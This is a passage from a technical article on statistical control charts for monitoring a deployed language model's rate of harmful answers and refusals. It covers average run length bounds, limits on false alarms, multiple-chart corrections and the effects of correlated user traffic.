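A simpler guarantee covers the number of false alarms over a fixed stretch of time. Let the chart keep running after each alarm, and let N be the number of alarms in the first m periods, all of them in control. Each period contributes 1 to N if it has an alarm and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is its probability of an alarm. Expected values add up whether or not the quantities are independent, so

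E[N] = Pr(P₁ ≤ α) + … + Pr(Pₘ ≤ α) ≤ mα.

This requires only each p-value to be valid on its own. A daily chart at α = 0.01 therefore averages at most 3.65 false alarms a year, regardless of any dependence between days. In the running example, the limit is about 1.9.

Dependence between periods changes when the alarms come but does not raise this limit. The table below compares three ways of producing uniform p-values at α = 0.01. In the last row, one random draw supplies the p-value for every period.

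| How the p-values are related | ARL in periods | Expected alarms in 100 periods | Pattern of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 1 | Scattered at random |
| Rotating by α each period | 50.5 | 1 | One every 100 periods |
| The same value every period | Infinite | 1 | In 1% of cases every period, otherwise never |

The last row also shows that dependence can lengthen the ARL. The ARL in that row is infinite because 99% of such charts never raise an alarm, while the other 1% raise one every day.

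By Markov's inequality, if the expected number of false alarms is at most mα, the probability of k or more is at most mα/k. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, used this argument for a fixed set of hypotheses tested together, again with no assumption about dependence. For 100 days at α = 0.01, the chance of five or more false alarms is at most 20%. If the days were independent and each had exactly a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would be 0.34%.

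Lehmann and Romano give a construction that attains the limit, even though the gap looks large. Applied to this case, it picks five of the 100 days at random. Those five days share one p-value, uniform between 0 and 0.05, and the other 95 share another, uniform between 0.05 and 1. Any given day has a 5% chance of being among the five, so its p-value is uniform overall. One time in five, the p-value shared by the five days is at or below 0.01 and all five raise an alarm. Otherwise, no day raises an alarm.

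The limit on the count holds when the number of periods is fixed in advance. An operator who stops at the first alarm can see a higher rate. With the rotating chart, for example, each run contains one alarm and lasts 50.5 days on average, which is nearly two alarms per 100 days. If the p-values are valid given the past, the limit also holds under any stopping rule that uses only what the operator has seen so far. This also gives a short proof of the stronger bound for later alarms.

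### The wait for the k-th alarm

An operator might budget for several investigations, or do a full audit only after the fifth alarm. Let Rₖ be the period in which the k-th alarm comes, so that R₁ is the ordinary run length. Nguyen and Wang's bounds on its in-control average are

- (1 + k/α)/2 when each p-value is valid on its own;
- k/α when each is valid given the past.

The first follows from Markov's inequality. The k-th alarm comes by period m exactly when the first m periods contain at least k alarms, and the probability of this is at most mα/k. This is the union bound with α/k in place of α, so the same sum gives the result.

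For the second bound, Nguyen and Wang write that they know no elementary proof, and they use a theorem about martingales, the mathematical model of a fair game. The method that Ramdas applies to repeated alarms is simpler. We count a period only if fewer than k alarms came before it. Whether a period counts depends only on earlier periods, so the chance of an alarm in a counted period is at most α whatever the history. Summed over all periods, the expected number of alarms in counted periods is at most α times the expected number of counted periods. There are Rₖ counted periods and they contain exactly k alarms, so k ≤ α · E[Rₖ], which gives the bound E[Rₖ] ≥ k/α. (If the expected wait is infinite, the bound holds trivially.) Setting k = 1 gives the bound of 1/α again.

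The argument fails when each p-value is valid on its own but not conditionally on the earlier ones, because the absence of earlier alarms can then make an alarm more likely. On the rotating chart, the chance of an alarm given none so far rises from 1% on the first day to 100% on the hundredth.

The bounds, in periods, for the first and fifth alarms are:

| α | First alarm, valid on its own | First alarm, valid given the past | Fifth alarm, valid on its own | Fifth alarm, valid given the past |
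|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 20 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 100 | 250.5 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 500.5 | 1,000 | 2,500.5 | 5,000 |

Independent uniform p-values attain k/α exactly, because the wait for the k-th alarm is the sum of k waits that average 1/α each. No process attains the weaker bound for k above 1. Markov's inequality is exact only if the count is always zero or k, but the count rises by at most one per period, so it has to pass through the numbers in between. A process can still come very close. Suppose that alarms come on five days in a row, followed by 495 quiet days, in a repeating cycle, and that the operator starts at a random point in the cycle. Each day then has a 1% chance of an alarm, and the average wait for the fifth alarm is about 254.5 days, four more than the bound.

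Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo had already proved the 1/α bound in a more general setting in *E-detectors* (2022). They introduced the e-detector, a running measure of evidence. When the process is in control, the measure's expected value is at most the expected number of periods so far, whenever the operator chooses to stop. They proved that an alarm rule that waits for the measure to reach 1/α has an ARL of at least 1/α. For p-values that are valid given the past, the number of alarms so far, divided by α, is an e-detector, and it reaches 1/α at the first alarm. Nguyen and Wang add a direct proof for ordinary p-value charts and a bound that still holds when validity given the past fails.

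### What the bounds guarantee

The stronger result is that the expected time of the first alarm is at least 1/α for every process in which the null hypothesis is true in every period and each p-value is valid given the past. This includes such processes that the operator did not foresee. The weaker result has the same form.

The true ARL can be much longer than the bound. Simulations that reuse a baseline gave average run lengths above 1,000 periods at α = 0.01. A chart that reported a p-value of 1 every day would have an infinite ARL and so satisfy both bounds, but it would never detect anything.

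The ARL is also an average over hypothetical repetitions, while an operator sees only one run of the chart. If many identical services were all in control, each with its own chart, their first false alarms would come after at least 100 days on average, though some would come in the first week. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) calls ARL control "only a mean constraint" for this reason. A false alarm on day 3 is therefore no evidence that the guarantee has failed.

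The bounds measure ARL in monitoring periods. If a chart checks the model every hour at α = 0.01, its ARL is guaranteed to be at least 100 hours, or just over four days, even under the stronger condition. To guarantee an ARL of 100 days, the operator would have to lower α to 1/2,400.

The ARL is an expected value that assumes the process stays in control for as long as the chart runs, so it does not describe a run in which the model changes on day 40. The limits on early alarms still apply to the 39 days before the change. At α = 0.01, the chance of a false alarm in those days is at most 39% if each p-value is valid only on its own, and at most about 32% if each is valid given the past.

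The limit on the expected number of false alarms is the guarantee least affected by changes in the model. Lehmann and Romano sum the chances of a false rejection over only the true hypotheses. An operator can likewise sum the chances of a false alarm over only the in-control days, provided each p-value uses only its own day's batch. Suppose the model misbehaves from day 40 to day 100 and then returns to normal. The year has 304 in-control days, so the expected number of false alarms is at most 3.04, regardless of what happened on the other 61. This calculation treats the dates of the change and the repair as fixed. If engineers repair the model because of an alarm, the number of in-control days depends on the data, and the operator needs p-values that are valid given the past. The expected number of false alarms is then at most α times the expected number of in-control days.

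## What an average run length leaves unsaid about false alarms

The length of a single run can differ widely from the average. If days are independent and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the average run length (ARL) is 100 days. Half of such charts raise a false alarm by day 69, and about one in ten does so by day 11. Another one in ten runs for more than 229 days, and these long runs pull the average well above the median.

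### How widely run lengths vary

With independent days, the run length R follows the geometric distribution,

Pr(R ≤ m) = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

At α = 0.01, the run length to the first false alarm has a standard deviation of 99.5 days, almost as large as its mean of 100 days. The most likely day for the first false alarm is day 1, because a first alarm on any later day also requires that no earlier day had one. The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm for this chart and for the running example, where an alarm at 12 harmful answers has a false-alarm rate of 0.52%.

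| Days of monitoring | False-alarm rate 1% (ARL 100) | Running example (ARL 192) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 4% |
| 30 | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 41% |
| 365 | 97% | 85% |

The geometric distribution is memoryless, so a long run without a false alarm does not make one more likely. If the average run length is 100 days, the expected wait for a false alarm is still 100 days after 200 days without one.

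For an hourly chart at the same α, an ARL of 100 periods is only about four days, which means 88 false alarms a year. If the hours are independent, about one day in five contains a false alarm.

Kenett and Pollak (2012), in *On assessing the performance of sequential procedures for detecting a change*, warn that average run lengths "do not tell the whole story". They review other measures, including the probability of a false alarm.

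### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

A chart can have a high ARL and still often raise a false alarm early. For example, a chart that raises its first false alarm on day 1 half of the time and on day 199 otherwise has an ARL of 100 days. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) raises this objection to relying on the ARL alone and also requires that, for a target ARL of γ, the chance of a false alarm in the first m periods be at most m/γ. P-value charts meet a limit of this kind because the union bound gives Pr(R ≤ m) ≤ mα. With α = 0.01, the probability of a false alarm on day 1 is at most 1%.

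Over a year of daily tests at α = 0.01, the union bound on the chance of a false alarm is 365 × 0.01 = 3.65, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year needs α = 0.05/365, or about 0.000137. If days are independent, α can be only slightly higher, at about 0.000141.

Limiting the chance of a false alarm over a fixed horizon also guarantees a minimum ARL. Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019), in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection*, show that if the chance of a false alarm in the first N periods is at most δ, the ARL is at least N(1 − δ). A 5% limit over a year therefore implies an ARL of at least 347 days for any chart. If a p-value chart meets that limit by lowering α, and its p-values are valid given the past, its ARL is at least 7,300 days, or 20 years.

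The price is a less sensitive chart. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods which control the probability of a false alarm often take longer to detect a change. For the running example, with 500 prompts a day and a normal harm rate of 1%, the cost looks like this:

| Guarantee the operator wants | α | Alarm at | Daily chance of an alarm if the harm rate doubles |
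|---|---|---|---|
| ARL of at least 100 days | 0.01 | 12 harmful answers | 30% |
| At most 5% chance of a false alarm in 30 days | 0.0017 | 14 | 13% |
| At most 5% chance of a false alarm in a year | 0.00014 | 16 | 5% |

The ARL guarantee in the top row assumes that each p-value is valid given the past, while the other two guarantees need each p-value to be valid only on its own. When days are independent, the average wait to detect a doubled harm rate rises from about 3 days in the top row to about 21 in the bottom row.

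An ARL does not guarantee a limit on the chance of a false alarm ever occurring, which some operators may want. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, lists inferring such a guarantee from the ARL as a common pitfall. Independent tests with a constant α above zero will eventually produce a false alarm with probability 1, however long their ARL.

One solution is to shrink α over time so that the daily values add up to the permitted total. An operator could set α on day t to 0.05/(t(t + 1)). These values sum to 0.05 over an endless run, so the union bound keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. In the running example, the alarm threshold would then rise from 11 harmful answers on day 1 to 17 on day 30 and 20 on day 365. A late change is therefore much harder to detect than the same change in the first week.

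Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, use the same idea for charts that accumulate evidence, with thresholds that grow with the logarithm of time. They define latency as the delay that a detector exceeds only with a small, fixed probability. They prove that this latency grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon for any detector with a fixed limit on the probability of a false alarm over the whole horizon.

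Tartakovsky (2009), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems*, states that limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm, with no end date, leaves the worst-case average detection delay without an upper bound. Tartakovsky considers such a limit "too strong to be useful in applications" and prefers limits over a shorter window. That seems right for a service that an operator expects to monitor for years. A 5% limit over a month or a quarter is more practical, and the operator can renew it.

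### Mei's criticism and local constraints

The statistician Yajun Mei criticized the ARL more directly in a 2008 paper, "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?" *Sequential Analysis* published it with eight discussion pieces and Mei's responses (Mei's publication list, 2023). According to Kuhn and colleagues' summary, Mei's examples include charts that have an infinite ARL but still detect a real change after a finite delay. This looks paradoxical because a chart with an infinite ARL would normally be expected to almost never raise an alarm.

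A chart can have an infinite ARL and still be likely to raise a false alarm within months when "normal" covers several possible states and the operator doesn't know which one applies. Suppose a chart's daily false-alarm rate is fixed for each service but varies between services, uniformly between 0 and 2%. The average rate is 1%, so each day's p-value can still be valid on its own. A service with rate q waits 1/q days on average, and the average of 1/q over this range is infinite because a few services have rates extremely close to zero. For a randomly chosen service, the chance of a false alarm is 25% in the first 30 days and 86% in the first year. The median wait is 80 days, so an operator who knew only that the ARL was infinite would badly misjudge this chart.

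Mei proposed other measures, including an expected false-alarm rate, which averages how often alarms occur rather than how long they take to arrive. In this example, it gives a sensible answer of 1% a day. In *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"*, Schmid and Knoth (2008) compared several control charts on Mei's new measure. In a reply cited in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), Tartakovsky agreed that the ARL is questionable when observations are not independent draws from one distribution. Another respondent pointed out that the ARL had become the usual measure for many good reasons.

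The best argument for keeping the ARL is that, for many standard charts, it approximately determines the whole run-length distribution. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, studied charts whose running statistic is a Markov process, meaning that its next value depends on the past only through its current value. Under their conditions, once such a chart has run for a while without an alarm, its chance of an alarm in the next period is nearly constant. With a high alarm threshold, the run length is then close to exponential, the continuous counterpart of the geometric distribution, so its mean approximately fixes the probability of a false alarm by any given time. This result doesn't cover Mei's examples or a p-value chart whose operator can't say how the days are related.

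Several statisticians have therefore preferred to limit false alarms locally, within every window of a given length. One of the published replies to Mei, *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008), joined the "attack on the traditional constraint" and proposed local probability limits. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 paper by Tze Leung Lai. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, compare two versions for a window of m periods:

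- the unconditional version limits Pr(ℓ < R ≤ ℓ + m), the chance that the first false alarm falls in the window, for every starting point ℓ;
- the conditional version limits Pr(R ≤ ℓ + m | R > ℓ), the chance of a false alarm in the window given that none has come before it.

After some quiet months, an operator wants to know how likely a false alarm is in the next 30 days, and the conditional version limits that chance. It is also stricter. Sokolov and colleagues prove that if the chance of a false alarm in the next m periods never exceeds δ, the ARL is at least 1 + m(1/δ − 1). A 5% limit over every 30-day window thus guarantees an ARL of at least 571 days. The proof divides time into blocks of m periods, and the chart has a probability of at least 1 − δ of getting through each block without a false alarm.

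For most charts, these local probabilities are hard to calculate, so Kuhn and colleagues use the simpler limit on the first N periods. The probabilities are easier to bound for p-value charts. If each p-value is valid on its own, the union bound limits the unconditional probability of a false alarm in an m-day window to mα, or 30% for 30 days at α = 0.01. If each is valid given the past, the conditional probability is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, or 26% for the same window.

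Validity alone does not limit the probability of a false alarm given that none has occurred so far. With the rotating p-values that attain the weaker ARL bound, any particular 30-day window contains the first alarm with probability at most 30%, but after 70 days without an alarm, a false alarm in the next 30 days is certain.

### What share of alarms are real

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how often real changes happen as well as on the false-alarm rate, so an alarm at α = 0.01 is not necessarily 99% likely to be real. Suppose that real drift occurs once in 300 days, that the chart always detects it with one alarm, and that engineers repair it quickly. An exact 1% false-alarm rate produces about three false alarms in those 300 days, so only about one alarm in four is real. If the service drifted once a month instead, about three in four alarms would be real.

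In general, if drift occurs once in D days and the chart catches a fraction d of drifts, with each detection counted as one alarm, then

share of alarms that are real ≈ d / (d + D × false-alarm rate).

Reducing α improves this share only if the chart still catches the drift. Suppose that each drift doubles the harm rate in the running example for ten days and that days are independent. With drift once in 300 days, the thresholds for a 100-day ARL and for a one-year limit compare as follows:

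| Alarm at | Drifts caught within ten days | False alarms in 300 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 harmful answers | 97% | 1.6 | 38% |
| 16 harmful answers | 38% | 0.02 | 95% |

The higher threshold nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than half of the drifts. An operator who judged the charts only by the share of alarms that were real would still choose it.

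*Using Run-Length Distributions of Control Charts to Detect False Alarms* (Moskowitz, Plante and Wardell, 1994) proposes using the run-length distribution to decide whether an alarm is genuine. This method doesn't help much for a Shewhart rule with independent days, because a false alarm is equally likely every day. If real drift is also equally likely to start on any day, the date of an alarm gives almost no information about whether it is genuine.

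Sending the panel again provides more evidence about whether the drift is real. A second batch with 12 or more harmful answers is 58 times as likely under a doubled harm rate as under the normal one. If the two batches are independent, a second alarm raises the probability of real drift in the example from 38% to about 97%. A second batch without an alarm lowers that probability only to about 30%, because the chart misses a doubled harm rate on most days, so it would be a mistake to close an investigation just because the alarm did not repeat.

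### Many charts at once

Operators rarely watch only one chart, and ten models with two panels each need twenty. If the charts are independent and each has a 1% daily false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. The joint ARL, the average wait until the first false alarm on any chart, is then about 5.5 days. The expected total is 73 false alarms a year, whether or not the charts are independent.

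The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of charts. With twenty charts, each raises an alarm only at a p-value of 0.0005 or below. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 20 × 0.0005 = 1%, even if the charts are dependent. Equivalently, twenty times the day's smallest p-value, capped at 1, is a valid p-value. The ARL bounds therefore apply to the whole group, whose ARL is at least 50.5 days if each p-value is valid on its own and at least 100 days if each is valid given the past of all twenty charts.

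In the running example, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 12 harmful answers to 15, which lowers the daily chance of detecting a doubled harm rate on one panel from 30% to 8%. The correction is also needlessly strict when charts tend to move together. If all twenty always had the same p-value, their joint false-alarm rate would be 1% without any correction.

A looser approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms. Nguyen and Wang cite two papers from 2009, by Grigg and colleagues and by Li and Tsung, that use this approach to monitor several processes at once. The standard procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the day's K p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/K, and raises an alarm on the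 k charts with the smallest p-values. The usual proof assumes independent p-values, though the result also holds under some forms of positive dependence.

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure can detect problems that Bonferroni's correction misses when one cause affects many charts. Suppose a faulty system prompt gives five of the twenty charts p-values of 0.002. Bonferroni's correction at α = 0.01 raises no alarm, because 0.002 exceeds the limit of 0.01/20 = 0.0005. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure at the same level raises alarms on all five, because the limit for the fifth-smallest p-value is 5 × 0.01/20 = 0.0025.

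A procedure that controls the false discovery rate each day can still produce mostly false alarms over a year. On a day when every service is in control, any alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of raising one. At the 10% rate that many applications allow, independent uniform p-values produce a false alarm on one in-control day in ten, for a joint ARL of 10 days. In a year with a single brief change, the operator would have about 36 days with false alarms, even though the daily false discovery rate never exceeded 10%. An operator who needs a long joint ARL must therefore set this rate as low as the α for a single chart.

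### The "cry wolf" experiment

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms from five common drift detectors over simulated 30-day periods, using about 30,000 census records with 14 features. Each day, a detector compared a batch of 50 to 500 records with a fixed reference set. Singh repeated every setting with five random seeds. In the no-drift runs, the batches came from the reference data, so every alarm was false.

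The population stability index, a popular measure in credit scoring, did worst on small batches. It sorts the data into bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference share. Singh used the standard alarm limit of 0.2 at every batch size. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on an average of 12.2 days with batches of 150 and 1.6 days with batches of 200, and on no days with batches of 300. The fixed limit doesn't account for the greater variation in small samples, and a fixed limit on the harm rate fails for the same reason.

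Singh also tested the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and two kernel methods that compare whole records, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD). In the paper's tables, each method's average number of alarms is identical with and without a Bonferroni correction at all ten batch sizes. At a batch size of 200, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised one alarm in 150 simulated days either way, and MMD raised none. Singh nevertheless reports in the summary that the correction reduced false alarms, and in a figure caption calls the reduction substantial for all three methods at a batch size of 200.

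A test at the stated 5% level should raise about 75 false alarms in the 1,500 simulated days across all batch sizes, but MMD raised 9 and LSDD raised 17. The paper gives its corrected level as 0.007, which would produce about 10. (Dividing 0.05 by 14 gives 0.0036.) The uncorrected runs may therefore have used the strict threshold too, although the paper does not say so. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence about how much the correction helps. It also does not measure the loss of sensitivity the paper describes, because the tables report detection rates only for the uncorrected versions.

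A low false-alarm count is a poor way to choose a detector. MMD rarely raised a false alarm, but it also failed to detect any of the shifts Singh introduced, including a 20-year shift in age. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised about as few false alarms and detected the age shift on 90% of the days in the drift period.

Singh drew each no-drift batch at random from the same data, so the simulated days differed only by chance. A real service also has weekends, news events and answers that tend to fail together, so an operator using the same detectors would probably see more false alarms than Singh did.

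## Correlated responses, within a day and between days

When answers from the same day are correlated, the day's count can vary more than the binomial formula allows. The p-value may then be invalid, in which case neither lower bound on the average run length (ARL) applies. When only the results of different days are correlated, each p-value can still be valid on its own. The chart then keeps the weaker bound of (1 + 1/α)/2 but may lose the stronger bound of 1/α.

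### Correlation between days often lengthens runs

The weaker bound covers a worst case in which rotating p-values space false alarms evenly. A real service is more likely to have good and bad spells. False alarms then bunch together, with longer gaps between the bunches, so the average wait for the first false alarm tends to grow.

For some charts this is a theorem. Suppose that each day's result gives a statistic Zₜ with mean 0 and variance 1 when the process is in control, and that the chart raises an alarm when Zₜ is at least c away from zero in either direction. Suppose also that the statistics are jointly Gaussian, meaning that any weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution. Šidák's inequality then gives

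Pr(|Z₁| < c, …, |Zₘ| < c) ≥ Pr(|Z₁| < c) × … × Pr(|Zₘ| < c),

whatever the correlations between days. If c gives a two-sided test at level α, each factor on the right is 1 − α. So the chance of m days without an alarm is at least (1 − α)ᵐ, and summing over m gives an ARL of at least 1/α, even though the p-values are not valid given the past.

Schmid (1995), in *On the run length of a Shewhart chart for correlated data*, proved this result and calculated how much longer the runs become. At α = 0.01, if every pair of days has the same correlation, the ARL is 115 days at a correlation of 0.1, 243 at 0.3, 1,190 at 0.5 and 67,179 at 0.7. Correlation that fades with time has far less effect. In an autoregressive process, each day's value is a fixed fraction β of the previous day's plus a new random shock, so the correlation between values k days apart is βᵏ. With β = 0.5, Schmid's simulated ARL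 was 111 days.

These results hold only if the chart uses the correct variance. Engineers often report that autocorrelation causes more false alarms, and Schmid traces this to charts that use the variance of an independent process. With β = 0.5, the variance of the daily values is a third larger than the variance of the shocks. A chart that used the shock variance would have a false-alarm rate of 2.6% instead of 1%.

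The running example uses a one-sided test, which Šidák's inequality does not cover. Slepian's inequality gives the same bound for one-sided tests if no two days are negatively correlated. Both inequalities apply to Gaussian statistics, and a daily count of harmful answers that averages five is only roughly Gaussian.

### Nguyen and Wang's autoregressive simulation

Nguyen and Wang tested two charts on a simulated in-control autoregressive process with normally distributed values, using 100 runs per setting. The plain chart computes a two-sided p-value from each day's value and ignores the correlation. The second chart is valid given the past, even though the operator doesn't know the autoregressive coefficient β. For each possible β, subtracting β times yesterday's value from today's and rescaling the remainder gives a p-value. The chart uses the largest of these p-values, which is never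 smaller than the one for the true β. It therefore raises an alarm only when today's squared value exceeds yesterday's by at least c², which is 6.63 at α = 0.01.

| β | α | Plain chart: mean run length (standard error) | Chart valid given the past: mean run length (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 84.9 (8.2) | 123.8 (13.2) |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 119.8 (13.7) | 279.6 (29.1) |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 22.6 (2.0) | 30.3 (2.7) |
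| 0.5 | 0.05 | 22.5 (2.1) | 39.0 (3.2) |

The first row's average of 84.9 is below 100 because of chance, not correlation, and it is within two standard errors of 100. Nguyen and Wang write that only the weaker bound, 50.5 days, applies to the plain chart. But the process is Gaussian and the test is two-sided, so Šidák's inequality guarantees an ARL of at least 100. Schmid also proved that the ARL never falls as β rises from zero, so the true value at β = 0.1 must lie between 100 and the value at β = 0.5, which is about 111.

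The second chart is less sensitive. If the days are in fact independent and the mean shifts by two standard deviations, the plain chart raises an alarm on 28% of days. Once the shift has lasted more than a day, the second chart raises one on only about 12%, because yesterday's value is high as well.

### False alarms that come in clusters

Correlation between days changes when false alarms occur, but not the upper bound on their expected number. In the extreme case, where each chart gets the same p-value every day, a few charts raise a false alarm every day and the rest never do.

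Schmid's example with a correlation of 0.5 between all pairs of days is a milder version. Each day's statistic combines a component that never changes with one that is new each day. The ARL is 1,190 days, but a service has a false alarm about once every 3,700 days if its permanent component is zero, and about once every 20 days if that component is two standard deviations from zero.

When the correlation fades over time, the clusters of false alarms are short. In the autoregressive process with β = 0.5 and α = 0.01, a false alarm today raises the chance of another tomorrow from 1% to about 10%. A second alarm is therefore weaker evidence of real drift. In the running example, a second alarm from an independent repeat raised the probability of real drift from 38% to about 97%. If a passing disturbance makes a false alarm ten times as likely to recur, the probability rises only to about 78%.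 An operator should therefore wait before repeating a test, so that a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, has time to clear.

### Correlation within a day

Correlation within a day is more serious because it can invalidate the p-value itself. Suppose 100 users each send ten live requests, making a batch of 1,000, and the model normally refuses 10%. One user's requests tend to resemble each other, so suppose also that any two answers to the same user have a correlation of 0.3, while answers to different users are independent.

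The variance of the total is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all pairs. Each response has nine partners from the same user, and each partner adds 0.3 of a response's own variance. So

variance = n p(1 − p) × (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 3.7 × the binomial variance.

The standard deviation of the daily count rises from 9.5 refusals to 18.2. The limit for a one-sided test at a nominal 1% is 2.33 binomial standard deviations above the mean, or about 122 refusals. That is only 1.21 true standard deviations above the mean, so an unchanged model exceeds it on about 11% of days. If days are independent, the ARL is about 9 days, well below even the weaker bound of 50.5.

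Correlation also makes alarms more frequent when the monitored event is rare. In a live-traffic version of the running example, 50 users send ten requests each and 1% of answers are harmful. If users' individual harm rates follow a beta distribution that gives the same correlation of 0.3, the daily count of harmful answers reaches the alarm threshold of 12 on 8.4% of days instead of 0.52%. The ARL falls from 192 days to about 12.

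The same calculation works for any source of correlation. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρk, where ρ is the correlation between two responses that share a source and k is the average number of other responses in the batch from the same source. A disturbance that affects the whole day correlates each response in a batch of 500 with the other 499, so even a tiny correlation can substantially increase the variance. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.7% on a random half of days and 1.3% on the rest. The correlation between two responses from the same day is then less than 0.001, but the variance of the count grows by 45% and the false-alarm rate rises to 1.7%.

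A fixed test panel has no users, but shared disturbances such as server load still affect it. Sending each panel prompt several times is not a problem, because differences between fixed prompts reduce the variance of the count. But an operator who draws 50 new prompts a day and sends each one ten times faces the same problem that repeated users cause. Weidener and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.022 between refusals of the same protein-design prompt. With ten responses per prompt, this would raise a nominal 1% false-alarm rate only to about 1.7%. Their figure is a share of the total variance across 19 models, which includes differences between the models, so the correlation for a single model could be higher.

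### Repeated users, bursts and cycles in real traffic

Most requests to a deployed model can come from a few clients. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes traffic on Alibaba's cloud service, where a client may be one person or a whole application. For one small language model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. In a random sample of 500 of those requests, each would share its client with at least about 14 others on average. If outcomes for requests from the same client had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the measured refusal or harm rate would be at least five times the binomial figure. A reasoning model's traffic was less concentrated, with ten of 25,913 clients sending half of the requests. About a tenth of that model's requests came from multi-turn conversations.

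Chat users also come back often. *RAW* (2026) analysed public conversation logs, including 36,410 conversations with one GPT-4 Turbo version, selected to contain more risky requests. Of these, 92.9% came from an IP address that appeared more than once. Treating such conversations as independent makes standard errors too small, according to the paper. Their refusal rate also rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024, perhaps because the mix of requests changed. When the rate drifts slowly like this, it is more similar on neighbouring days than on distant ones.

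Treating correlated turns as independent can make results look more certain than they are. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) found 67 statistically significant associations in 202 conversations when it pooled all the turns, but only 35 remained after it allowed for dependence within conversations. Just four people produced all 202 conversations, so the proportion may not apply elsewhere.

Requests also arrive in bursts. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed 6.12 billion requests to one hosting platform. About half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, too fast for someone typing. Most models had bursty traffic, and busy periods tended to follow busy periods. Traffic peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, also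 found bursts and overdispersed request counts on a global marketplace, but no pronounced daily cycle in volume. They attribute the lack of a pronounced cycle to the marketplace's worldwide customers.

Those traffic studies measure when requests arrive, not whether the model refuses them. A busy hour distorts the refusal rate if one client sends thousands of near-identical prompts, but not if the requests are as varied as usual. The studies don't measure the correlation between refusals or harmful answers from the same user, so the 0.3 in the example is an assumption, and an operator has to estimate the true figure from labelled responses.

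A model's answers to an unchanged prompt may also follow a cycle. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no long-term trend but report that daily and weekly rhythms explain 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. The peak-to-trough range was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The amplitudes in their table would explain only about 10% of the variance, so the effect may be smaller than reported. They suggest that providers use less demanding computation when servers are busy, but they did not test this.

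The study tested one model on one physics problem and did not measure refusals. Still, sending a test panel at the same hour every day takes no extra effort and keeps a daily cycle from looking like drift, though it does not remove a weekly cycle.

### Removing the effect of repeated users

The simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen response per user per day. If users are independent draws from one population, the count is binomial again and each day's p-value is valid. The chart then has the weaker bound, but it has the stronger one only if the batches are also independent between days, which is doubtful when the same people return.

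This discards a lot of data. In the live-traffic example, only 50 of 500 responses remain, and the chart would detect a doubled harm rate on only 1.8% of days. Discarding responses also changes what the chart measures, because a person who sends one request now counts as much as a client that sends a thousand.

The operator also has to know who the users are. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) identifies users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, only by scrambled internet addresses, and it treats its user-level results there with caution. One cleaning step removed 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 each. Separate accounts are not always independent. Nixon and colleagues saw many users of one model become active at the same time and suggest that some may be related accounts that spread their traffic to stay under usage limits.

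Testing user-level totals wastes less data than testing one response per user. The operator adds up each user's harmful answers and treats each total as one observation. If the distribution of these totals is known, the operator can calculate how often their sum reaches a given level. In the live-traffic example, the threshold for a 1% test rises from 12 harmful answers to 19. The false-alarm rate is then 0.9%, and the chart detects a doubled harm rate on about 9% of days, five times as often as with one response per user.

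In practice, the distribution is unknown, so the operator can use a permutation test instead. The operator pools today's users with users from a baseline period, repeatedly draws a random group the size of today's, and counts how often the group's total is at least as high as today's. The count must include today's actual grouping. The p-value is valid if today's users and the baseline users are exchangeable when nothing has changed. Like the first remedy, this test does not help with a disturbance that affects all users on the same day.

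### Limits based on day-to-day variation

Limits based on past variation between days can allow for such disturbances. The statistician David Laney proposed a chart of this kind, the p′ chart (pronounced "p-prime"), for rates that vary more than the binomial distribution allows. In *Improved Control Charts for Attributes* (Laney, 2006), Laney explains that the usual chart for proportions raises too many false alarms because the underlying rate itself changes over time. The p′ chart is built in four steps:

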